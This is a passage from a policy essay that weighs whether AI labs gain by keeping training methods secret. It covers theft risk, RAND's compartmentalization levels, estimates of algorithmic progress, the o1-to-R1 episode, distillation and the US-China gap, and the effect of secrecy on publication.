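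The logs could catch someone copying a training method as well as a model. But when Anthropic describes the thefts that its recommendations should prevent, it refers to model weights. It mentions training methods elsewhere in the policy, as an example of what it may remove from its published risk reports. Anthropic says much less about protecting these methods from theft than about withholding them from the public.

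A reasonable explanation for this is that the policy is about catastrophes, and a stolen model can do harm immediately, while a stolen method must first be used to build a new model. Anthropic may also protect its methods as ordinary trade secrets without saying publicly how. Still, outsiders can't tell from the policy how well Anthropic protects them.

Anthropic's more recent statements have the same emphasis, since the security reason it gave for delaying training concerned weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to other projects, including alignment. OpenAI's 2024 security proposals also centred on weights, but described the attackers too vaguely to match them to one of RAND's classes.

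### How much outsiders can check

A lab's promises about security are weak evidence about its defences unless somebody checks them. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information and publicly available products. An assessor can tell from reading a security policy whether it is ambitious, but not whether employees follow it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors with inside access to examine a lab's information security as well as the safety of its models.

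Amodei said in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's. If they look at security as well as safety, they could give the public a better idea of whether the company's defences work.

A disclosure in August 2026 showed how far a lab's practice can differ from its policy. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that, for 11 months, the filters didn't run on traffic from Anthropic's platforms for collecting human feedback. About 50,000 contractors had access to the unfiltered models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic admitted that many of the vendors' checks weren't good enough to stop people who wanted to build such weapons.

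The contractors could use Anthropic's models but not read its research, so no training methods leaked. The incident matters here because Anthropic, one of the labs that writes most about security, left a gap open for nearly a year and relied on other companies to decide whom to trust. RAND lists suppliers with access to a lab's information as a route for theft, and the hack of the data supplier Mercor is an example.

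OpenAI did not call the FBI after the 2023 break-in, but it did call about the recorder in its conference room, so it may now take such incidents more seriously. However, finding the recorder didn't necessarily prevent a loss of information.

These incidents can't show how often theft succeeds, because not all of them become public. But specialists don't think the defences are adequate. Gekker and colleagues wrote in 2026 that AI labs, governments and other organisations had yet to adopt systematic security practices, and that labs faced threats from states that no single company could handle. Their experts ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the top priority. Deterrence of this kind has to come from governments, because labs can improve their defences but can't threaten states with consequences.

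For a method that China badly wants, the 80% row of the table therefore seems closer to the present situation than the 20% row. This judgement is based on what the labs say they can't do and on security experts' opinions, since nobody has published a measured rate. A company without a spy agency behind it probably has a much lower chance of stealing a particular method, and withholding the paper delays it much more.

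### The least careful lab

When several labs know a method, the gain from withholding it depends on the security of all of them. Suppose three labs know it, and each has a 20% chance of having it stolen. If the thefts are independent, a rival has a 49% chance of getting it from at least one of them. In the original example, withholding gains 5.6 months instead of 8.2, provided all three labs withhold it. If one of the three is careless and has an 80% chance of having it stolen, the combined chance rises to 87% and the gain falls to about 2.2 months.

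A common security standard would help, and RAND has compared four ways to set one. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government and the AI industry. They rated self-regulation low for the security it would achieve and for how many labs would comply. Companies' voluntary promises had been inconsistent.

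The researchers rated government-enforced standards high on both counts, because regulators could inspect labs, test their defences and suspend the operations of those that failed. These standards would also burden companies the most. Rules for firms that sell AI to the government, or an industry body that certifies its members, would burden them less but would miss any lab that chose not to take part. These ratings are judgements about schemes that don't exist yet, but the three-lab example gives a reason to care about coverage in particular, since a thief can choose the lab that stayed out.

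## How long a secret method stays valuable

A secret method eventually loses its value even if nobody steals it. Rivals may discover it themselves, copy the results it produces, or find something better. Anyone who expects secret methods to give the United States a lasting lead assumes that rivals will be slow to do any of these.

### How fast methods improve

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gave one of the first estimates of how quickly training methods improve. It measured how much computing it took to train a program to recognise images as well as AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012. By 2019 the amount had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months.

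Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Their estimate is now mostly of historical interest because its data stop in 2023. It implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a critic who thinks the true figure may be about ten times smaller. The two effects are hard to separate because labs were buying bigger computers while they improved their methods. But even a tenfold correction would lengthen the halving time by only about three months.

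A newer estimate uses a wide range of tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They assume that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability, *C*, and the test's difficulty, *D*:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply scores rise on that test. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%.

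They then relate capability to the computing used in training, *F*:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

The number *k* is how much extra computing raises capability, and *b* is the quality of the methods. Models in the same generation of Meta's Llama use the same methods, so *k* was estimated by comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations. The average was 0.168. Among the best models of their time, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

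Estimates range widely, from 1 (no progress) to 50. The value of *k* is based on only 12 models, and data from the newest Llama generation alone would put the yearly gain at 20-fold.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in computing needed | Value of a six-month lead in methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 1.3× the computing |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.6× |
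| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Many tests of language models | 6× (range 1–50×) | 2.4× (range 1–7×) |

Faster progress makes access to current methods more valuable to a rival with fewer chips. By the newest estimate, a Chinese lab that caught up on six months of methods would gain as much as it would from more than doubling its chips.

But faster progress also makes each secret go out of date sooner. If the computing needed for a given result falls sixfold a year, a method that halves it is worth less than five months of ordinary progress. A lab that had one such method and then stopped inventing would lose its advantage in that time, even if nobody else ever learned the secret, so a lab needs a steady supply of new secrets to stay ahead.

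Progress may have sped up further in 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI was helping with the research (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

### Methods that work best at large scale

All three estimates assume that a better method helps a small developer as much as a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by training small language models and removing one improvement at a time. Most of the improvements had each raised training efficiency by less than a factor of two, and together they had raised it by less than a factor of ten.

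The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the older design it replaced when models had to reach a low standard, and 29 times as efficient when they had to reach a higher one. Projecting this trend to much larger models, Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the progress they could explain up to 2023 to two changes: the switch to the transformer, which Google had published, and DeepMind's discovery, also published, that labs should train smaller models on more text.

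Some researchers have concluded that better methods have helped developers with a lot of computing power more than those with little. If so, a rival short of chips would gain less from a stolen method than the headline estimates suggest.

When a method works better at larger scale, how much a rival gains from stealing it depends on how many chips the rival has. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with made-up numbers. A method makes training 1.1 times as efficient for a small model that takes 10^20 operations to train, and 4 times as efficient for a large one that takes 10^25. If the gain grows steadily between those sizes, a rival with a tenth of the larger budget would still get about a threefold gain. In this example, a university would have little use for the method, but a Chinese company would get most of the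 benefit.

The real numbers could be quite different, because Gundlach and colleagues projected from models with at most 29 million parameters (learned numbers) to leading models, which have many billions.

### What Kaplan's figures mean for a rival short of chips

In his December 2026 post, Kaplan said that better algorithms had been the main source of growth in model capabilities over the past few years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new records.

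About 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, could do 10^26 operations in three months. A large Chinese company could probably buy, rent or smuggle that many. If it also had Anthropic's methods, a shortage of chips might not stop it from training a similar model. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

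This makes secrecy look more important. In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) pointed out that some proposals for international agreements would let researchers publish their methods because governments could monitor the big computing clusters needed to use them. That plan works less well if the clusters can be fairly small. Someone replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, so the largest ones may still have needed bigger clusters.

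Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that labs usually keep their training compute figures secret for competitive reasons, and that releasing Anthropic's own would hurt it competitively. He also said that Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than other labs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If he is right, Anthropic has methods that well-funded American competitors have not yet matched. But he can't see those competitors' figures, and companies tend to rate their own engineering highly.

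Kaplan added that computing is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need it to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a rough formula for this, in which the speed of progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

By this formula, a rival with equally good researchers and a tenth of the computing would progress at about 35% of the leading lab's speed. It would need 14 months to discover what the leading lab discovers in five. Such a lab has a lot to gain from other people's methods, because it can skip experiments that it lacks the computing to run.

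Kaplan's statement seems to conflict with Anthropic's May policy paper, which said that most gains in AI performance had historically come from using more computing, but the paper covered more than a decade and Kaplan was writing about recent years. Both treat research computing as the source of better methods. If they are right, a secret should last longer against a rival with few chips than against one with many.

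### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 and did not publish the method. DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well, on 20 January 2025, along with a paper explaining how it had trained the model. The two releases were 130 days apart.

The secret method behind OpenAI's o1 was very valuable. The model was no better than the earlier GPT-4o at the basic task of predicting text, but scored 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability, compared with 127 for GPT-4o, as 机器之心 reported. The improvement must therefore have come from what OpenAI did after the first stage of training. The gap between the two models is 0.51 on Ho, Denain and colleagues' scale. With their average *k*, a lab would need about 21 times as much computing for training to get that improvement without better methods. That figure overstates the value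 of the training method, because o1 also uses much more computing each time it answers a question.

The method also sped up progress across the field. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on a combined index of tests began rising almost twice as fast in about April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's later *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

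OpenAI hid most of what o1 wrote while reasoning and showed users a summary, but it couldn't sell the model without revealing some information. OpenAI said in its launch post that it had used reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to teach the model to reason at length before answering, and that results kept improving with more of this training and more time to think. The post also included a few examples of the full reasoning. Anyone with an account could see which problems o1 solved and how long it took. Competitors therefore knew that the approach worked, roughly what kind of training it involved, and that it was worth funding.

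DeepSeek still had to work out a training method. It gave an existing model maths and coding problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded the model for correct answers and correct formatting. DeepSeek used a reinforcement-learning technique it had published in February 2024, which has the model try each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the average. With no human examples of reasoning to copy, the model went from solving about 16% of the problems in a hard maths competition to more than 70%.

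That version's output was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added more stages of training. It began with a few thousand worked examples and alternated reinforcement learning with more ordinary training. It also reported which methods had failed, including grading every step of the reasoning and searching through many possible next steps. OpenAI had published a paper in 2023 in favour of grading each step, so the open literature may have led OpenAI's rivals in a less useful direction.

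DeepSeek may have had help from OpenAI's models, which OpenAI alleged it had distilled. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek said it had not trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI, but that the web pages used to train the underlying model might include text written by other companies' AI. Copying o1's reasoning would have been difficult because OpenAI hid most of it. Google had also released a reasoning model in December 2024, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI published its own method in the same week as DeepSeek. Several capable labs could probably work out the method once they knew it was possible.

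The four months count only from o1's release, though, and OpenAI had the method before that. Journalists reported on a secret reasoning project at the company in November 2023, and later reports said it led to o1. If so, the method stayed secret for at least 14 months. OpenAI protected it for longer by keeping the model private before launch than by withholding the paper afterward.

By the time R1 came out, DeepSeek had caught up with OpenAI's September model, but OpenAI had already announced a better one. That model, o3, scores 149 on Anthropic's index.

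A lab that knows a method may still need time to get its full benefit. In late 2026, nostalgebraist noted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024 but Anthropic's only in late 2025, and suggested that both changes might have come from large-scale training in reasoning, which reached Anthropic later. If so, a rich American lab needed most of a year after DeepSeek's paper to get the full benefit.

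There are reasons to doubt this. METR thinks help from AI explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Anthropic had also made large gains from later stages of training by February 2025, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model was no better at predicting text than its predecessor but scored 140.5 on the index, up from 132.9.

The method behind o1 probably lost its value faster than most secret methods do, because customers could see what it achieved. Rivals learn much less about methods used only in unreleased models, because they can't study or distil a model they can't use. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic had an internal model that scored 186.3 on its index, while its best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4.

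### The gap between American and Chinese models

American labs have more chips than Chinese ones. If they also had a large and lasting lead in methods, their models should be far ahead.

The gap between US and Chinese AI has been small and, by some measures, shrinking. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research company, estimated that it averaged 10% to 15% over the year before June 2026. Its estimates for May and June were 9% and a record low of 6%, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily put the gap at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

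Estimates given in months sound larger. Anthropic said in May that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese models, and Amodei later said the lead was rarely more than 6 to 12 months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of pressures including export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

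Both kinds of figures can be right. If the best models get nearly full marks on a test, two models released nine months apart can score within 3% of each other. All of these figures cover only models that outsiders can test, so they leave out whatever the labs are using internally.

The gap between the models is probably larger than the gap in methods, because Chinese labs also have fewer chips. Suppose a Chinese lab trains with an eighth of an American lab's effective compute and a quarter as many chips. Its methods are then half as efficient as the American lab's. If methods improve sixfold a year, that twofold gap is less than five months of progress.

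Distillation distorts the comparison in the other direction, since a lab that trains on an American model's answers can build a better model than its own methods would allow. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore separate the progress Chinese labs make with their own chips, talent and data from the progress that comes from American sources. These sources include smuggled chips, distillation, spying, returning researchers, and research help from American models. They argue that the important question is how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. If most Chinese progress came from American sources, Chinese labs would slow down too.

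Nobody has measured the two parts, but a total gap of less than a year makes it unlikely that American labs are keeping many important methods from China for several years. They could still have some secrets that old if Chinese labs have made up for them in other ways.

Anthropic's plan for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 relies on chip controls and stopping distillation, not on making secrets last longer.

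### What Chinese labs publish

DeepSeek's R1 paper ended OpenAI's secret for everyone. A university in Canada or a start-up in Texas could read the method on the same day as a Chinese lab and download the weights for free. In December 2024, DeepSeek had also published a detailed report on the underlying model, covering its design and how much chip time it took to train. Leading American labs were no longer releasing that much about their best models.

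An American lab that withholds a method can lose the benefit even if its security is perfect, because the first capable lab to rediscover the method may publish it. In that case, secrecy keeps the method from weaker countries, criminals and universities only until publication.

In return, American labs can read DeepSeek's papers and use its improvements without revealing their own, so Chinese openness helps each side catch up where it is behind. It also gives outsiders some of their best evidence of how Chinese labs made their progress and whether they needed to steal anything.

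Chinese labs' openness may not last. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that they seemed to be moving away from open release and keeping their best models proprietary. If they also published fewer methods, American methods would stay secret longer from everyone except the Chinese labs that had rediscovered them. American researchers would lose access to Chinese ideas, and people arguing for American openness would lose one of their better examples.

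### Researchers who change employers

A researcher who leaves a lab knows which methods worked, which failed, and what colleagues planned to try next. Toner considers such moves a common way for secrets to spread.

Chinese companies have hired senior people from American labs. ByteDance recruited a long-serving Google researcher in early 2025 to lead its basic AI research, and by the end of that year Tencent had made a former OpenAI researcher its chief AI scientist. Both appointments were open and lawful. Such people would be worth hiring even if they never revealed a secret, because they know how to run a large research team and can recognise a promising experiment.

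The legal line between a researcher's own skills and a former employer's secrets is hard to enforce. If a researcher proposes an experiment at a new company and it works, nobody else can easily tell whether the idea came from general experience or from a confidential result.

Hiring can also spread a secret in stages. An American lab may hire someone from OpenAI, and a Chinese company may later hire one of that person's new colleagues. Each person who learns the method gives recruiters one more person to approach.

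A lab can try to delay its researchers' moves to competitors. Google DeepMind has reportedly made some British employees wait up to a year, on full pay, before joining one. The expense suggests that the company thinks a researcher's knowledge stays valuable for at least several months, and the one-year limit suggests that much of that value is gone by then. If methods improve sixfold a year, a lab using year-old methods needs six times as much computing to get the same result as a lab using the latest ones.

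California law makes such agreements almost impossible to enforce, and most leading American labs are based there. Changing the law would make secrets last longer, but it would also slow the movement of ideas between American companies, which has helped the industry grow. Toner favors careful vetting of the people who know the most sensitive secrets over broad measures that would drive away foreign researchers.

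### Copying a model's answers

Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can reduce the value of a secret method without revealing it. The copier may never find out how the original lab taught its model to write good code, but it gets many examples of good code to train on.

Distillation has ordinary uses. Google researchers developed an early form of it in 2015, and the company makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones. In the R1 paper, DeepSeek described training smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced largely with R1. One of these models did much better on maths than a model of the same size that had learned by trial and error.

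In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude, using more than 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. That is 20 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment, though an exchange with Claude may not be as useful as a full record of R1's reasoning. The accounts would have averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach.

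Withholding papers and imposing need-to-know rules can't stop this kind of copying, because the copier is a customer and needs only the model's answers. A lab can hide the model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, or close suspicious accounts. But it has to give customers answers to stay in business, and Toner notes that strict controls are likely to block legitimate users as well.

In 2026 the White House published a memo on the issue, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said in a joint warning that six AI companies based in China had used large-scale distillation to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic's earlier accusation had covered three companies and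 one lab's models.

Chinese accounts of distillation differ. DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's reasoning for R1, but Anthropic's May paper cites an article in a state-owned Chinese outlet that described distillation as a "back door" that Chinese labs depend on. It also cites a former ByteDance researcher who said Chinese labs use distillation to avoid building their own supply of training data.

None of this establishes how much distillation has helped. Toner thinks it gives Chinese labs a real boost but is probably not the main reason they have stayed close to American ones. She points out that distillation can replace only some stages of building a model, and that a company still needs its own chips, engineers and methods. She thinks several other causes matter at least as much, including the skill of Chinese researchers.

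She made this judgement in April, before the joint warning, but the warning was about the scale of the copying, and a company can collect millions of answers and still get most of its progress from elsewhere. Anthropic gives distillation more weight, and it has a commercial interest in stopping people from copying its products.

People also disagree about whether labs can do much about distillation. tilmanr and Schaeffer want to focus on it because it may matter a good deal and looks easier to fix than the other ways Chinese labs benefit from American work. Toner thinks it is unclear how well labs can defend themselves, and worries that a narrow campaign against distillation would take staff away from threats such as hacking. She recommends making it easier for labs to share information about suspicious customers. Labs already share some, but their lawyers have advised them to limit this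 in case it breaks competition law.

The crackdown could eventually show who is right. If labs block most of the copying and Chinese models soon fall further behind, distillation probably accounted for much of their progress. If the United States tightens its chip controls at the same time, it will be hard to tell which change slowed them down.

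## How need-to-know rules work and what they do to publication

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built RAND's higher security levels around compartmentalization, because employees can leak only what they know. They also can't write papers about what they aren't allowed to know, so need-to-know rules may reduce what a lab publishes.

### One question at five levels of security

The RAND team illustrates the rules with a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who is on the team that chooses a lab's training data. Another team has found a training recipe that matches competitors' results with much less computing. To decide which data to collect next, Chen needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data.

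In a lab with no restrictions, Chen asks a colleague in a chat message. The colleague pastes the whole recipe, with its settings and the analysis behind it, into a channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. A thief who gets into any of those accounts has a secret worth hundreds of millions of dollars in saved computing. The lab can't tell afterwards how many copies exist.

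At level 1 of RAND's scale, the lab encrypts and logs its messages and keeps documents in one place, but any employee can open any team's files. Chen can read the full recipe, and so can anyone who steals one employee's password.

Need-to-know begins at level 2, as a habit. Only the training team and people with a specific reason can open the team's files. Chen's manager passes her question to the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how the data mix affects efficiency, so she gets her answer without seeing the recipe. This depends on managers' judgement, and RAND suggests that they share narrowly by default and ask anyone who wants wider access to justify it.

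At level 3 the lab formally defines its compartments in writing, gives each a codeword that reveals nothing about the contents, and lists who may enter. In the example, ALPINE is the training recipe and SUMMIT is the data work. Members sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment, and the login system enforces the list. Chen never sees an ALPINE document. Instead, the compartment's owner approves her request, and an ALPINE researcher writes a summary that leaves out the recipe's techniques and settings. Monitoring software raises an alert because nobody has sent anything from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. The same software could expose an insider who asked one compartment after another for material.

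Level 4 adds separate encryption keys for each compartment, so a hacker who controlled every SUMMIT server still couldn't read ALPINE's files. Two ALPINE staff must approve Chen's request. Her copy of the summary contains a unique marker that would identify her as the source if it leaked. Her computer also tags any document she writes using the summary and blocks her from copying it to an unapproved place without a recorded exemption.

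At level 5 the two teams work in separate, shielded buildings. Nobody can belong to two of the most sensitive compartments at once, and anyone who moves between them must wait first. Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. She sends her question through administrators who can't see technical material. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer checks it, and staff hand it over on a storage device at a set meeting point. A spy agency that wanted both teams' secrets would have to recruit someone in each team or break into each building.

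Chen gets a usable answer at every level, but she started with a precise question and knew which team to ask. Researchers also get ideas by noticing something odd in another team's results, and Chen can't request a summary of a result she has never heard of.

### What the labs do

OpenAI calls its need-to-know rules "information tenting". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which summarises a Financial Times report, says the company limited each project to staff it had "read into" that project. While developing the reasoning model o1 in 2024, the company separated the project's code, data and conversations from the rest of its work. According to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, only people with clearance for o1 could discuss it in shared parts of the office.

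One person told the Financial Times that OpenAI's rules became very tight and "you either had everything or nothing". This was a crude way to compartmentalize, because anyone with access could leak the whole project, while people without it couldn't get even the kind of summary that Chen receives at level 2. OpenAI later improved the system by giving more people access to the parts they needed but not to the rest.

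McKay dates the start of the changes to summer 2024 and says they accelerated after DeepSeek released R1 the following January. OpenAI added fingerprint scanners, kept some technology on computers with no outside connection, and blocked internal systems from accessing the internet without approval. The Decoder reported that the company described the measures as part of a broader investment in security, not a response to any particular incident. However, tenting could not prevent the distillation that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of.

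Anthropic adopted similar rules earlier. Amodei said in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company told staff about each improvement in training efficiency only if they needed to know. Very few people could therefore leak all of the improvements, though more people could leak a single one. He avoided giving details that might help an attacker.

Google DeepMind's best-known restrictions are on publishing papers. According to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the lab had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The aim was to stop competitors from benefiting. DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing and that the new policy would let its teams keep contributing to the wider field.

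A six-month embargo is a moderate policy, since it gives the lab a useful lead and outsiders still get the paper eventually. But the Financial Times also reported that it had become harder to publish work that might expose weaknesses in Google's products. Holding back a paper about a product's faults doesn't protect a training method, and it is the kind of secrecy Toner warned against.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what independent evaluators could publish, because they feared the findings might reveal trade secrets. An evaluator who sees confidential material to test a model may need the company's permission to report the results.

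### How the rules could reduce publication

RAND doesn't recommend that labs publish less, and says some methods could be shared to advance science. Still, several of its measures could affect publication.

| Level | Measures that could affect publication |
|---|---|
| 1 | Confidentiality agreements that cover methods |
| 2 | Sharing sensitive research only with people who need it |
| 3 | A separate agreement for each compartment; sensitivity labels on documents |
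| 4 | Review of papers, blog posts and social media that might touch on sensitive work; approval for foreign travel |
| 5 | No discussion of protected methods outside secure areas; stricter travel limits |

RAND includes a formal review of papers only at level 4, so a lab could meet the lower levels without one. But labs don't adopt RAND's measures in order. DeepMind reviews papers for commercial reasons, and a lab can do that while leaving its files open to most staff.

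Even without a review, need-to-know rules reduce the number of people who can write a paper. At level 3, Chen could describe what she learned about data but couldn't explain how the training recipe produced her results. An ALPINE researcher could explain the recipe but couldn't see her data. They could write a full paper together only if the lab gave somebody access to both compartments. Colleagues who would normally read a draft and catch mistakes might not have access either.

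Confidentiality agreements bind employees, so the lab itself remains free to publish. They matter more when a researcher leaves and wants to write about a project the lab has dropped. Current staff may also avoid trouble by not writing about an idea when they aren't sure whether the agreement covers it.

Reviews take time, and reviewers have a reason to be cautious, because they may get the blame if a paper gives away something valuable, but hardly anyone outside the lab will know if they block a harmless one. RAND's level 4 would make approval harder. If Chen drafted a paper using the ALPINE summary, her computer would tag the draft, and she would need an exemption to send it out. At level 5, no researcher could belong to both ALPINE and SUMMIT, so the lab would struggle to find a reviewer who could tell whether a paper about one revealed something about the other.

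Travel limits keep researchers from giving talks and answering questions at conferences, where others often learn the practical details that papers leave out. A lab can still post a paper online, but its researchers get less out of publishing if they can't attend the conference.

### Could clear boundaries lead to more publication?

Compartmentalization might help researchers publish. If a lab has never decided what is secret, a nervous manager may treat everything as secret. Once the lab has listed its most valuable methods and restricted access to them, it can release other work with less argument. RAND's level 3 would provide such a list, because it requires every document to be formally labeled by sensitivity.

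A company can publish AI research while keeping strict internal secrecy, as Apple has done. Apple has long kept employees on one project from learning about others, and its researchers published very little about AI until December 2016, when its head of AI research announced that they could start. One of their first papers, on making computer-generated images realistic enough to train other programs, shared the top award at a leading computer-vision conference in 2017. In 2024 Apple published a detailed account of how it trained a family of models that handle both text and images.

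But Apple had need-to-know rules for years while it published almost nothing, so the rules can't explain why it started publishing. Apple changed its publishing policy, and it had a good reason to, since many of the researchers it wanted to hire cared about publishing. It was also behind the leading labs in language models by 2024, so it had less to lose than OpenAI by describing its methods.

DeepSeek is another company that has combined tight control of its staff with open publication. The Decoder reported that its employees have to hand over their passports and can't travel freely outside China, yet the company published its method for training R1. Such restrictions evidently don't prevent a company from publishing if its leaders want to.

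A need-to-know boundary leaves other work free to publish only if the lab draws it narrowly. RAND's examples include separating new model designs from data processing, existing abilities from future plans, and general methods from those that apply only to dangerous abilities. A lab that protected only a few recipes could publish much more than one that treated everything about training as a single secret compartment. Labs don't publish lists of their compartments, so outsiders can't tell which approach they have taken.

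### What paper counts can show

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. It splits the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

| Company | Papers after dividing credit |
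|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 |
| Microsoft | 369 |
| Meta | 64 |
| OpenAI | 64 |
| Anthropic | 62 |

Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that output fell across the group between 2023 and 2024, especially at Google DeepMind. They thought DeepMind might be holding papers back from competitors. They also pointed out that it had changed from a pure research lab into the developer of Gemini, Google's main AI product, and people building a product have less time to write papers.

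Output also fell at Microsoft and at three of the universities: Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. Need-to-know rules at AI companies are unlikely to have caused the fall at universities. A fall in universities' publications on generative AI is also odd because interest in the subject was soaring. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counted 12,026 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2024, ten times as many as in 2014. The database that Strauss and colleagues used may have missed some recent papers, which would make the fall at the companies look larger than it was.

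The company totals are incomplete in other ways. The team searched the database for terms such as "language model" and "transformer" in titles and abstracts, so it may have missed relevant papers that used other words. It collected research directly from the OpenAI and Anthropic websites but not from Meta's, so Meta's total is probably too low.

Changes in where companies publish could also distort a count of conference papers. According to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), large technology companies now depend less on top conferences to get their research noticed and cited. A company that moved its work from conferences to its own website would appear to publish less, even if it revealed just as much.

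The bigger problem is that a count gives every paper equal weight. A lab could replace one paper explaining how it trained its best model with three about minor tests, and its total would go up. A better measure is what labs reveal about their main models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, number of parameters, dataset size or training time for several of their largest systems. Stanford (2025) noted that Meta published a long paper on Llama 3.1 but no technical report for Llama 4. Google was so late with its report on Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether it was keeping its public commitments.

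These examples show that the labs reveal less, but not that compartmentalization is the reason. The dates suggest that it wasn't the original reason. OpenAI stopped describing its main models in detail in March 2023, more than a year before the tightening that McKay describes. Companies were also writing a shrinking share of papers jointly with universities from about 2021, according to *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Labs probably withheld papers and restricted internal access because their methods had become very valuable.

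Labs could separate the two effects using their internal review records. They could compare how many papers a team submitted before and after its project became restricted, and how many the reviewers delayed or refused. If restricted teams stopped submitting papers, need-to-know rules would be a likely cause. If they submitted as many as before but reviewers refused more of them, the publishing policy would be the main obstacle. A lab could release yearly totals without revealing anything about its methods.

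### What the rules cost in research speed

SiliconANGLE reported that tenting made it harder for OpenAI's teams to work together and slowed development. OpenAI hasn't published a measurement of the slowdown, and the 10% figure in Aschenbrenner's argument was only an example.

Need-to-know rules could greatly limit the exchange of ideas within a lab. If 100 researchers can all talk freely, 4,950 pairs of people might exchange an idea. If the lab splits them into five compartments of 20, only 950 of those pairs, about a fifth, can still talk freely. If the secrets are evenly divided among the compartments, each person can also leak only a fifth of them. Most of the separated pairs would never have had anything useful to say to each other, but nobody can know in advance which ones would have.

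Compartments can also lead teams to repeat each other's failures, since a researcher who can't see another team's failed experiment may spend weeks and a lot of computing time on the same idea. Scientists on the Manhattan Project complained about compartmentalization for similar reasons.

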